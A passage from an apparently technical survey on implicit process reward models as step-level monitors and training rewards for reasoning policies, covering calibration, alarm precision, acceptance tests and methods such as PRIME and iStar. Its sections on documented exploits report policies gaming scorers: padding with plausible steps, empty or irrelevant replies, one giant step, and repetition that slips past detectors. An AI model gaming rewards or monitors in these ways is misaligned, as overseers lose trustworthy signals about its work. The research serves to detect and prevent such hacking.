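The errors were mostly overestimates and were largest on the hard AIME problems, where a reviewer would most need a warning. The 0.004 is less impressive than it looks because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a monitor that always showed zero would do about as well.

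Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many solutions to sample for each question, up to 64. The uncalibrated scores were so overconfident that the system usually stopped after one, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 46.7% of MATH problems. With recalibrated scores, it used 36% of the full sampling budget and solved 62.2%, close to the 64.4% it solved with all 64 samples. An overseer who used the uncalibrated scores to choose which traces to read would similarly read too few.

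Standard recalibration methods apply one curve to every score. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the score's log-odds by a constant chosen on held-out data. This fails if a score of 0.8 corresponds to a 70% chance of success on one kind of problem and a 20% chance on another. Park and colleagues instead retrained the PRM's output layer, whose input, the hidden states, carries information about the type of question and the position in the trace. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success probability. For the 10% quantile, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, which yields a cautious lower estimate.

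*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also found that PRMs overestimate success. Its method learns all the quantiles together and keeps them in order, whereas a model that fits each quantile separately can put the 90th percentile below the 50th, for example. The method substantially improved calibration for PRMs that already ranked prefixes well. Recalibration helps little when a score ranks badly. Applying a single increasing curve to the scores doesn't change which step scores lowest, so it can move the alarm threshold but can't fix the lowest-step rule.

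These studies cover explicit PRMs. The calibration error of log-ratio scores has not yet been measured, but the same procedure would apply. A team would collect traces from the deployed policy, fit a small model that predicts the chosen event from the log-ratio score, the position in the trace and the policy's success rate on the question, and then measure the ECE on held-out questions. The team should split the data by question, because splitting by trace would put attempts at the same question in both the fitting and test sets.

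### Why most alarms can be false

Even a calibrated score needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and how useful the alarms are depends on how common errors are. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 traces and 5% contain an error. A monitor locates the error in 60% of those traces and raises no alarm on the rest. It also raises false alarms on 20% of the correct traces.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
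| Traces with an error | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Correct traces | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,200 | 7,800 | 10,000 |

The monitor's F1 on ProcessBench's definition is 0.69, which would be well above that of any published log-ratio scorer discussed so far. But only 300 of its 2,200 alarms are correct, a precision of 13.6%. This F1 doesn't reflect the low precision because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. The same monitor's precision would be 75% if half the traces contained errors and 2.9% if 1% did.

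The monitor is still somewhat useful. A reviewer would have to read 20 random traces on average to find one error, but would need to check only about seven flagged steps. The absence of an alarm is less informative, since it lowers the chance of an error only from 5% to 2.6%.

Changing the threshold trades missed errors for false alarms. The accuracies below are invented, but follow the usual pattern.

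| Threshold | Errors located | Correct traces passed | F1 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 75% | 60% | 0.67 | 375 | 3,800 | 9.0% |
| As above | 60% | 80% | 0.69 | 300 | 1,900 | 13.6% |
| Strict | 40% | 95% | 0.56 | 200 | 475 | 29.6% |
| Very strict | 20% | 99% | 0.33 | 100 | 95 | 51.3% |

The threshold with the best F1 produces more than six false alarms for each real error it catches. A team with few reviewers might prefer the very strict threshold, although its F1 is half as high. Most published comparisons choose the threshold by F1, which in effect assumes that errors are much more common than they are in many deployments.

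Longer traces make false alarms more likely. If a scorer wrongly flags a fraction *f* of sound steps, independently of one another, a correct trace of *n* steps passes with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 80% of correct seven-step traces to pass, *f* must be about 3.1%. At that rate, only 4% of correct 100-step traces would pass, and raising that to 80% would require an *f* of 0.22%. Real scoring errors aren't independent, so the pass rate may fall less steeply with length, but a threshold chosen on short ProcessBench solutions is likely to be far too sensitive for long traces.

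### Other checkers on the same benchmark

An implicit score is only worth using if it does better than the alternatives on the same traces. The table lists published ProcessBench results for several kinds of checker. The last column applies their Omni-MATH accuracies to 10,000 traces, 5% of which contain errors. It shows the best case because it assumes that every alarm on an erroneous trace points to the right step.

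| Checker | Kind | Average F1 | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Correct traces passed, Omni-MATH | Best-case precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Implicit PRM | 31.3 | 23.1% | 19.1% | 1.5% |
| FreePRM-7B | Weakly supervised PRM | 53.0 | 27.7% | 72.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Explicit PRM | 73.5 | 55.2% | 83.0% | 14.6% |
| GenPRM-7B | Writes a critique | 74.3 | 68.8% | 79.7% | 15.1% |
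| GPRM-14B | Writes a critique | 75.8 | 72.5% | 78.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted model | 61.2 | 36.6% | 90.9% | 17.5% |
| o1-mini | Prompted model | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% | 32.2% |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raises fewer than half as many false alarms as GPRM-14B, so its precision is higher, although its F1 is 14.6 points lower. Which is better depends on how serious a missed error is.

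For mathematics, a ready-made **explicit PRM** is more accurate than a log-ratio scorer and takes less compute to run. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5 with one forward pass, while the best log-ratio scorer in Gao and colleagues' tests, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 45.6 and needs two. The Qwen model's advantage comes largely from its labels. Its makers trained it on about 1.5 million samples and filtered out unreliable automatic labels. When Jia and colleagues compared training methods on the same 7-billion-parameter base and the same traces, the implicit PRM scored 32.5, and three explicit PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels scored between 27.8 and 30.8. A fourth explicit PRM, which learned to rank steps, scored 38.1. An implicit PRM is therefore a sensible option where good step labels don't exist.

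**Weakly supervised PRMs** need no step labels either. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives every step the outcome label of its trace, which mislabels the sound steps before an error. To reduce the effect of these wrong labels, the model divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a third "buffer" category. On a step labelled right, training raises the sum of "right" and "buffer", so the model can put doubtful steps in the buffer without penalty. A random factor sometimes removes the buffer from the sum, because otherwise the model could minimize the loss by putting every step in the buffer.

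FreePRM's F1 of 53.0 is far above EurusPRM's 31.3, though the two differ in training data as well as method. The result may also be unstable. When Sun and colleagues trained on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their data, the F1 was 49.1, 41.7, 44.3, 46.4 and 53.0. If more data can lower the score by seven points, a difference of that size between two methods may be weak evidence that one is better. These runs also show that F1 and precision can conflict. On OlympiadBench, the 20% version had the higher F1 (36.5 against 26.8), but the 60% version passed 89.4% of correct traces, compared with 69.3%. If 5% of traces contained errors, the 60% version's best-case precision would be 7.2%, compared with 4.1% for the 20% version.

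**Multiple-instance training** takes a more principled approach to the same missing labels. Jia and colleagues reason that a trace is wrong if at least one of its prefixes contains an error. Their model predicts an error probability *p<sub>t</sub>* for each prefix and combines them into one prediction for the trace:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

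Prefixes with high error probabilities get more weight, and a smaller α concentrates the weight on the highest. Taking only the maximum failed in practice. The last prefix contains the whole trace, so the model learned to evaluate that prefix and gave the others a trivial value. The weighted version scored 40.2 on the 7-billion-parameter base, compared with 32.5 for the implicit PRM. Jia and colleagues didn't include FreePRM in the comparison.

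The method came much closer to full supervision when Jia and colleagues used human annotations to label each trace by whether it contained any error, instead of by its final answer. Their best version nearly matched a PRM trained on every step label. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from right answers reached by wrong reasoning, not only from having one label per trace. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* likewise concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench, after a PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low.

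**Unsupervised PRMs** don't even need known final answers for training. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) insert a plus sign after each step before a proposed error and a minus sign after the error, then measure the probability a language model assigns to these signs. Scoring several traces together gives better judgments than scoring each alone, and they train a PRM to reproduce the joint judgments. The PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same 14-billion-parameter model scoring traces one at a time. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised version. Such a PRM could work in fields where answers can't be checked automatically, but its labels come from a model's judgments, so it tends to miss the same errors as that model.

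**Models that write a critique** score slightly higher than the explicit PRM in the table. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) writes a judgment of each step, using its earlier verdicts and the steps that come later. A version of the checker without access to the later steps flagged the wrong place in 37.6% of cases. Adding those steps reduced this to 15.7%, mostly because the checker no longer flagged exploratory detours as errors. A log-ratio can't use later steps, since a step's score depends only on the text up to the end of that step. But GPRM needs a complete trace, so it can't stop a policy mid-argument.

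GPRM also transfers to some extent beyond mathematics. On a benchmark of failed agent runs, the 14-billion-parameter version found the earliest wrong step 54% of the time, compared with 45% for a debugging system based on GPT-4.1. On ProcessBench, the highest score in the November 2026 comparison is 87.9, achieved by o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, so a current frontier model could probably match or exceed that score.

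Written critiques take more computation. An explicit PRM processes a ten-step, 500-token trace in one pass, and a log-ratio scorer does so in two. A critic that writes 200 tokens about each step has to generate 2,000 tokens one after another. Monte Carlo sampling with eight continuations per step, averaging 250 tokens each, generates 20,000. These lengths are illustrative, but the differences suggest running a PRM or log-ratio scorer on every trace and a critic only on the traces the scorer flags. The critic would remove many false alarms but couldn't recover errors the scorer missed.

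### Monte Carlo sampling as a checker

Monte Carlo sampling identifies correct steps only moderately well, which limits its use as a standard for judging the other methods. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels on PRM800K, counting a step as correct if any sampled continuation reached the right answer. Across seven models used to generate the continuations, the labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. Drawing more samples didn't solve the problem, because it only makes the estimate of value more precise.

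Self-correction accounts for part of the disagreement, because a false step counts as correct if a continuation fixes it and gets the right answer. The same paper used a language model to find such continuations and relabel them as failures. For continuations written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, agreement with people rose from 61% to between 68% and 71%, depending on the judge. PRMs trained on the labels also improved. Their average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the correction, and to 57.4 when the PRM also spent several rounds of training revising labels that differed strongly from its own predictions.

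A more basic obstacle is also that Monte Carlo sampling needs the right answer to grade the continuations, and an overseer checking a deployed policy usually doesn't have it. So the method can label training data and test a score's calibration, but it can't check answers to new questions.

### An acceptance test

A team considering an implicit score should test it on traces from its own policy, because a ProcessBench result is weak evidence of how the score will perform on traces with other formats, lengths and error rates. Before looking at any results, the team should write down how many alarms its reviewers can handle and what share of errors the monitor must locate.

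1. **Label a random sample of traces.** People who can see reference solutions mark the first wrong step, without seeing the scores. The random sample gives the error rate, which the precision depends on.
2. **Add more erroneous traces.** Measuring a 60% location rate to within five points takes about 400 erroneous traces, or 8,000 random ones if 5% contain errors. A second sample of suspicious traces is cheaper, but it must include right answers with faulty reasoning, since outcome labels mark those as successes.
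3. **Fix every setting on one set of questions and test on another.** The settings include the reference model, the division into steps, the decision rule and the threshold.
4. **Compare the score with simple baselines.** These should include a rule based only on a step's position, the policy's plain log-probabilities, a prompted model and an available explicit PRM.
5. **Repeat the test with small changes.** The team should paraphrase steps, move step boundaries and train a second scorer with a different random seed, then count how often the flagged step changes.
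6. **Report the results by group.** The location rate, false-alarm rate and precision should appear separately for short and long traces, and for right and wrong final answers. If reviewers will see probabilities, the report should also include the ECE for the event named on the display.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that the best rule based on position alone locates about 19% to 23% of the errors in three ProcessBench subsets. EurusPRM locates 23.1% on Omni-MATH, hardly more than the position rule, and flags four in five correct traces. FreePRM's 27.7% understates its advantage over the position rule, because FreePRM passes most correct traces and the rule flags all of them.

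Best-of-N accuracy can't replace these measurements, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting step-level results alongside outcome accuracy. It also warns that the test becomes circular if the final evaluator is the judge that supplied the training reward or another model from the same family. A team that trained its scorer on a model's verdicts therefore needs human labels for the test. The team should also repeat the test after each substantial update to the policy, since the error rate and the meaning of the score may have changed.

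The standard for passing depends on how the team will use the score. If the score decides what reviewers read first, it only has to help them find more errors per hour than the best baseline at the same cost. Leaving unflagged traces unread is much riskier and needs its own evidence. If people check 300 randomly chosen unflagged traces and find no errors, the team can be about 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged traces is below 1%. The monitor in the alarm example would almost certainly fail that check, because 2.6% of its unflagged traces contain errors.

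## Training a policy on implicit scores

The scorers discussed so far rated finished traces from policies not trained to earn high scores. Researchers also add implicit scores to the reward, because a score for every token gives a policy more to learn from than one outcome label per trace. The policy then changes in response to the scorer, so a scorer that passed an acceptance test before training may fail it afterwards.

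### Drift and optimization pressure

One way training can make scores less reliable as a measure of correctness is drift, in which the policy changes while the scorer stays fixed. The scorer then rates traces unlike those it learned from. Drift happens even if the score is not part of the reward. A policy trained only on outcome labels may start to write longer traces with different phrasing, and log-ratio scores are sensitive to wording. The true values change too, because a stronger policy recovers from mistakes that would have led an earlier policy to a wrong answer.

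Besides drift, a second problem is optimization pressure, which arises when the score is part of the reward. Every scorer overrates some traces. Training makes highly rated traces more probable whether or not they deserve their scores, so the policy learns to produce more of the overrated ones. Drift can make scores too high or too low, but optimization pressure favors traces whose scores are too high.

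Suppose a reference model answers correctly 50% of the time, gives an ordinary wrong answer 49.99% of the time, and writes an empty reply 0.01% of the time. A flawed scorer gives these replies 0.8, 0.3 and 1.5, respectively. To get the optimal policy, the earlier formula multiplies each probability by e<sup>score/β</sup> and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β optimizes the score more strongly.

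| β | Average score | Correct answers | Empty replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.55 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 62% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 92% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

As β falls, the average score keeps rising, while accuracy rises and then collapses. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines an update as inducing reward hacking if it raises the return under the training reward and lowers the return under the intended one. By that definition, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 induces reward hacking, but lowering it from 1 to 0.2 does not, although empty replies become 24 times as common over that range.

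Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy on its labels, and optimized against the proxy. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the gold score as rising to a peak and then falling, with the peak depending on the proxy's size, the KL penalty and the amount of preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent overoptimization with DPO and two related methods, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. DPO's reward is the policy's own log-ratio, so overoptimization can occur even when the score comes from the policy itself.

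A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that it does not fix a stale or exploitable reward. Clipping the reward and stopping training early don't fix it either, because they cap how much the policy can gain whether it earns the reward or hacks it.

### PRIME

One response to drift is to retrain the scorer as the policy changes. PRIME, the method of *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, does this with an implicit PRM, which needs only the outcome labels that training already produces. The policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, so every token's score is zero at first. Each round then goes as follows:

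1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions.
2. A program grades the answers. Mathematics answers get 1 or 0, and computer programs get the share of tests they pass. PRIME keeps only questions on which the policy's accuracy falls in a middle range.
3. The implicit PRM and the reference model process the answers, and their log-ratio gives each token a score.
4. The implicit PRM trains on the new outcome labels with the cross-entropy loss.
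5. PRIME combines the token scores with the outcome labels and updates the policy.

By default, the policy update uses the scores computed in step 3, before the PRM has learned from the new answers. Recomputing them after step 4 made the PRM more accurate but left the policy's training rewards about the same.

For token *t* of answer *i*, leaving out a discount factor, the advantage is

$$A^i_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T_i}\big(r_\phi(y^i_s) - b_i\big) + \big(R_i - \bar R_{-i}\big).$$

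Here *r*<sub>φ</sub> is a token's log-ratio score, *b<sub>i</sub>* is the average token score in the other answers to the same question, *R<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome label, and *R̄*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the other answers' average label. If answer *i* and one of the other three answers are right, the outcome part is 1 − 1/3 ≈ +0.67 for every token in answer *i*. The token part varies because it adds up the scores from each token to the end of the answer. A low-scoring step therefore lowers the advantage of its own tokens and all earlier ones, but not later ones.

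After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming tests, compared with 36.9% for the same algorithm with outcome labels alone. It also reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps.

PRIME tested whether updating the PRM matters by pairing right and wrong answers during training and measuring how often the PRM scored the right one higher. A PRM trained in advance and then frozen started with high accuracy but became less accurate as the policy trained, while PRMs that kept learning became more accurate. PRIME attributes the frozen PRM's decline to distribution shift, meaning that the policy's answers moved away from those the PRM was trained on. But the frozen PRM was also supplying the reward, so the policy may also have learned to produce wrong answers that the PRM scores highly. Running the frozen PRM on traces from a policy trained only on outcome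 labels would separate the two causes. The test also compared whole answers, so it doesn't show whether the updated PRM got better at finding wrong steps.

Another experiment compared using the scores as a baseline with using them as a reward. The baseline method subtracts the prefix score from the outcome label, as PPO does with its critic's prediction. The reward method adds the scores of later tokens to the outcome label.

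| Advantage computed from | Average over seven tests |
|---|---|
| Outcome label only | 36.0% |
| Outcome label minus PPO critic's prediction | 35.8% |
| Outcome label minus prefix score | 36.6% |
| Outcome label plus later token scores | 37.8% |

The scores gained 1.2 points more as rewards than as a baseline, probably because the rewards favored traces with high total scores rather than because they assigned blame more precisely. Write *q<sub>t</sub>* for the prefix score after *t* tokens. Used as a baseline, the prefix score gives token *t* the advantage *R* − *q*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. Used as rewards, the token scores from *t* onward add up to *q<sub>T</sub>* − *q*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, so the advantage is *R* + *q<sub>T</sub>* − *q*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. The two differ only by *q<sub>T</sub>*, the whole trace's score, which is the same for every token and so doesn't change how blame is divided among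 them.

### When updating makes the scorer worse

Gao and colleagues trained a Llama-3.2-1B policy with IPVRM, their implicit scorer that learns from every prefix. When they simply updated the scorer on the policy's latest traces, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen scorer.

They attribute the collapse to label imbalance. The policy solved only about 8% of its training problems, so nearly all the new labels were "wrong". A scorer can reduce its loss on such data by lowering every score, without learning what distinguishes right traces from wrong ones. They tried two corrections, both based on μ, the policy's success rate on the question:

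- **Reweighting** multiplies the loss on right traces by 1 − μ and the loss on wrong traces by μ. If one trace in ten is right, it gets a weight of 0.9, and the nine wrong ones get 0.1 each, which also adds up to 0.9.
- **Shifting the boundary** adds the log-odds of μ to the prefix score inside the loss. At μ = 0.1 this is −2.2, which the logistic function turns into 0.1. Setting the loss's margin aside, the scorer then predicts the question's success rate before it has learned anything, and only has to learn how a particular trace differs from the average.

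Either correction stopped the collapse, and using both worked best.

This result is compatible with PRIME's, because PRIME filters out the questions with the most lopsided labels. The PRIME paper notes that this balances the PRM's training data. The damage also depends on the model. With Qwen3-0.6B, which solved about 23% of its training problems, the policy trained with an uncorrected IPVRM still averaged 15.4% on five mathematics tests, compared with 14.5% from outcome labels alone and 16.7% with both corrections.

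Training with a poor scorer can be worse than training without one. On the same tests, adding DPO scores to the outcome labels gave 14.0% and adding the ordinary implicit PRM's scores gave 13.3%, both below the result with outcome labels alone. Adding IPVRM's scores, which locate errors better, gave 16.3%. Gao and colleagues also used the scores to raise or lower the probabilities of likely tokens that the policy had not sampled. With IPVRM, this raised the result slightly, to 16.7%, but the outcome labels don't cover those tokens, so the update depends entirely on the scorer.

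Even successful updating does nothing about false steps in traces that end correctly, since the outcome labels still count those traces as successes.

### Adding up step rewards

Even with a good scorer, the way reinforcement learning combines scores can train a policy toward the wrong behavior. The usual rule credits each step with the sum of rewards from that step onward. If plausible steps earn positive rewards, the policy can increase this sum by writing more of them, whether or not they help solve the problem.

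Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Stop Summation*, using an explicit PRM trained on human step labels. The table shows one of their training examples, which has three steps of general thinking followed by six solution steps. The first false step is step 5. Their alternative, minimum-form credit, has a temperature *T*, which they set to 1 in their illustration and 0.1 in training. The last column shows the credit recalculated at *T* = 0.1.

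| Step | PRM reward | Summed credit | Minimum form, *T* = 1 | Minimum form, *T* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (thinking) | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (thinking) | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
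| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Summed credit strongly encourages the thinking steps and discourages the attempt at a solution. A policy trained this way learned to write only the thinking.

Minimum-form credit treats a trace as no better than its worst step. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's reward, and later steps get nothing. To implement this with ordinary training code, Cheng and colleagues replace each reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with

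$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and add up the results as usual. A small *T* puts almost all the weight on the lowest reward. Extra plausible steps then earn almost nothing, which removes the incentive to pad. The method does not locate the error any better, though. At *T* = 0.1 the three thinking steps get the same penalty as the false step.

Log-ratio scores partly protect against padding. If an explicit PRM gives each of ten empty remarks 0.9, the remarks add 9 to the total reward. Log-ratio scores sum to the score of the whole trace, so the same remarks add only as much as they raise that score. Training can still push the policy toward traces whose total score is too high.

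Cheng and colleagues' PRM has an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, higher than any log-ratio scorer in the earlier comparisons. When a policy was trained on it with summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.5% before training. With minimum-form credit and no known answers, the policy's best saved checkpoint averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from outcome labels alone, but finding that checkpoint requires known answers. The 49.3% also doesn't reflect what happened at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

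Supplying known answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. The stability is better supported than the improvement, because 4.5 points of the five-point lead over outcome labels alone come from one test of 40 problems.

### Documented exploits

Cheng and colleagues describe two further exploits. In one, the training baseline penalized answers with many steps, so the policy put its whole answer into one very long step, which the PRM could score only once. In the other, the policy wrote replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it rated these replies as harmless openings even though no solution followed. Log-ratio scores have the same limitation.

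Gadetsky and colleagues saw similar behavior when they used their unsupervised PRM and a supervised version as rewards. Policies learned to write empty or nonsensical replies that the PRMs rated highly. The policy trained with the unsupervised PRM took much longer to hack its reward, stayed closer to the reference model, and wrote longer answers. In another setup with Qwen2.5-7B, the trivial replies disappeared, but the policy wrote one long step containing the full solution.

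Some exploits also get past the program that checks final answers. In a run that combined checking against known answers with doubled PRM rewards, Cheng and colleagues' policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended with the correct answer. The program marked them right, the policy produced more of them, and training collapsed within five updates. Using a detector to give repetitive responses a reward of 0 helped little, because the policy shifted to forms of repetition that the detector missed.

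### Confidence as the reward

A policy's own confidence is the easiest implicit score to obtain, since it needs neither a reference model nor outcome labels. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on this confidence. Some use the policy's token probabilities, and others reward agreement with the most common answer among several attempts.

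Their analysis of majority voting shows why such rewards eventually fail. Let *p* be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. An exact update with KL penalty β changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

which multiplies its odds by e<sup>1/β</sup>. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. With β = 1, two updates raise the wrong answer to 83% and lower the right one to 8%. Real updates go only part of the way, but as long as the majority answer stays the same and keeps gaining probability, the policy converges on it. He and colleagues show that other confidence rewards have a similar effect, making the policy surer of what it already preferred.

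They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward. At first it matched or beat training on known answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning changed when this happened, but even the most stable settings they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The five rewards they compared failed in different ways:

- Rewarding a whole answer's probability led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product.
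- Both entropy-based rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Majority voting and a measure of how far token probabilities are from uniform degraded more slowly.

He and colleagues also trained on each of 25 problems separately, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the policy only became more confident in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Confidence rewards can still help where the policy's confidence matches correctness. Training on six problems where the highest-rewarded attempt was usually wrong still taught the policy to solve two problems it had not trained on.

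Endogenous reward carries a similar risk. PRIME is less exposed, since its scorer learns from fresh outcome labels in every round.

### Errors that do no harm

Not every scoring error damages training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze which outputs gain probability under policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest case, where outputs share no features, an output's logit changes at the rate

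$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where *r*(*y*) is its reward and *V* is the policy's current average reward. An error therefore has little effect if the reward remains below average or the output is very improbable. If the average reward is 0.5, giving 0.2 to an answer that deserves 0 still makes the answer less likely.

Some reward errors help training. A policy can put so much probability on a mediocre output that it takes a very long time to shift to the best one. Scoring the mediocre output too low steers the policy away from it.

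The exemption for improbable outputs weakens as training continues. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, the initial probability below which an output counts as safe shrinks exponentially with training time. If the output features have length at most 1, each unit of time divides this threshold by about 22,000. This fits the earlier invented example, where a reply with an initial probability of 0.01% ended up dominating the policy. The theory covers only a single question, whole-output rewards, a simple linear policy and exact gradients, so applying it to step scores is an extrapolation.

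A scorer's accuracy may not be enough to show whether it is safe to train on. Shang and colleagues built accuracy measures that weight each ranking error by its likely harm to training. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. A monitor has to be judged differently, because a missed error in a rare kind of trace may not affect training but still matters to the person relying on that trace.

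### Step rewards for agents

Agents add a complication because they act over many turns and produce longer traces. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces iStar, which scores each turn as a whole, including the agent's reasoning and the action it takes. The turn's reward is a log-ratio score that compares the implicit PRM with the previous version of the policy, given the task and everything the agent has observed so far. iStar trains the implicit PRM with DPO on pairs of better and worse runs from the current policy. It standardizes the turn rewards and outcome rewards separately across a group of runs at the same task, then adds the two.

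The table shows success rates on WebShop, where an agent shops on a simulated website, and on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Liu and colleagues averaged each rate over three training runs.

| Training method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| PRIME (token scores) | 81.5% | – |
| iStar (turn scores) | 86.5% | 91.7% |

PRIME kept pace early in the WebShop runs, then stalled and fluctuated. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noise of token-level rewards over long runs. In a single-seed comparison, replacing iStar's turn scores with token scores lowered success on WebShop from 89.1% to 82.0%. Adding the turn scores to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%. The 89.1% is well above iStar's three-run average, so the true differences may be smaller.

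The evidence is weaker for tasks without a clear right answer. On SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well an agent achieves its goals. Liu and colleagues report gains of "14%" and "48%" in hard scenarios, but the scores rose by about 2% (from 7.92 to 8.06) and 7% (from 6.68 to 7.16). Here the implicit PRM's training labels depend on a goal-completion score, so updating the PRM cannot correct mistakes in that score. None of these experiments tested whether low scores on individual turns identified the agent's mistakes.

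### Warning signs

The clearest sign of trouble is a score that rises without a matching rise in verified accuracy. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests PRMs by tracking a policy's PRM reward and its true accuracy throughout training. An overseer needs held-out questions with known answers to do the same. Checking how well the scorer ranks fresh correct traces above incorrect ones, as the PRIME team did, can also show that the scorer is getting worse before the policy's accuracy suffers.

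Changes in the form of the traces can give earlier warning. Warning signs include longer or more repetitive traces, very short traces, fewer steps per trace and a rapid loss of variety. Tracking right and wrong answers separately helps. In Cheng and colleagues' run, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones well before the collapse. Highly repetitive right answers first appeared at training step 361, and the run collapsed at step 365. Cheng and colleagues saved checkpoints every 50 steps, so an overseer who examined only the checkpoints would have missed the repetitive right answers.

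A held-out checker is useful when answers are unavailable or the reasoning matters. The overseer can count how often it flags steps that the training scorer rates highly, and have people examine a sample of those steps. A checker that reads the whole trace is more likely to catch empty or unfinished answers. Developers should not use the checker as a reward or to choose between checkpoints, because either use would also put the checker under optimization pressure.

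The absence of hacking early in training is weak evidence that a policy won't hack later. *Controllable AI* describes a policy that tries a shortcut, fails, goes back to solving problems, and returns to the shortcut once it yields more reward than further improvement would. *SimHack* (2026) aims to predict when detectable hacking will begin. It samples the policy before training, estimates the probabilities of correct, hacking and other behavior, and simulates how training will change them. If the samples contain no hacking, it assumes a small positive probability, so its forecasts for unseen exploits depend on a guess. Even accurate starting rates may not be enough to predict hacking, since in the simulations of *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), runs with the same initial acceptance rate and share of hacked answers differed in whether and when hacking took over.

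An overseer who wants to use an implicit score as a monitor should keep a separate scorer out of the reward, so that the policy gets no direct reward for fooling it. That scorer will still drift and need fresh labels, and it may share weaknesses with the training scorer if both started from the same model.

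## When training rewards something other than correct reasoning

Keeping a scorer out of the reward removes the policy's direct incentive to fool it, but a score computed from the policy itself has a more basic weakness, which is that it reflects whatever training favored. At the optimum, each token's log-ratio score is the change in soft value, and soft value depends on the grader's reward. If the grader rewarded a false step, or if the step merely tended to precede right answers, training made that step more probable and raised its log-ratio. A mathematically wrong step can therefore get a high score.

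### One update with a rewarded error

Suppose a question asks for a formula that holds for every whole number *n*, and a program checks only the final formula. At some point the policy takes one of three steps:

- It derives the formula. This is sound but long, and 70% of such traces end correctly.
- It checks *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and declares that the pattern always holds. This proves nothing, but 90% of such traces end correctly.
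- It makes an algebra slip, after which 10% of traces end correctly.

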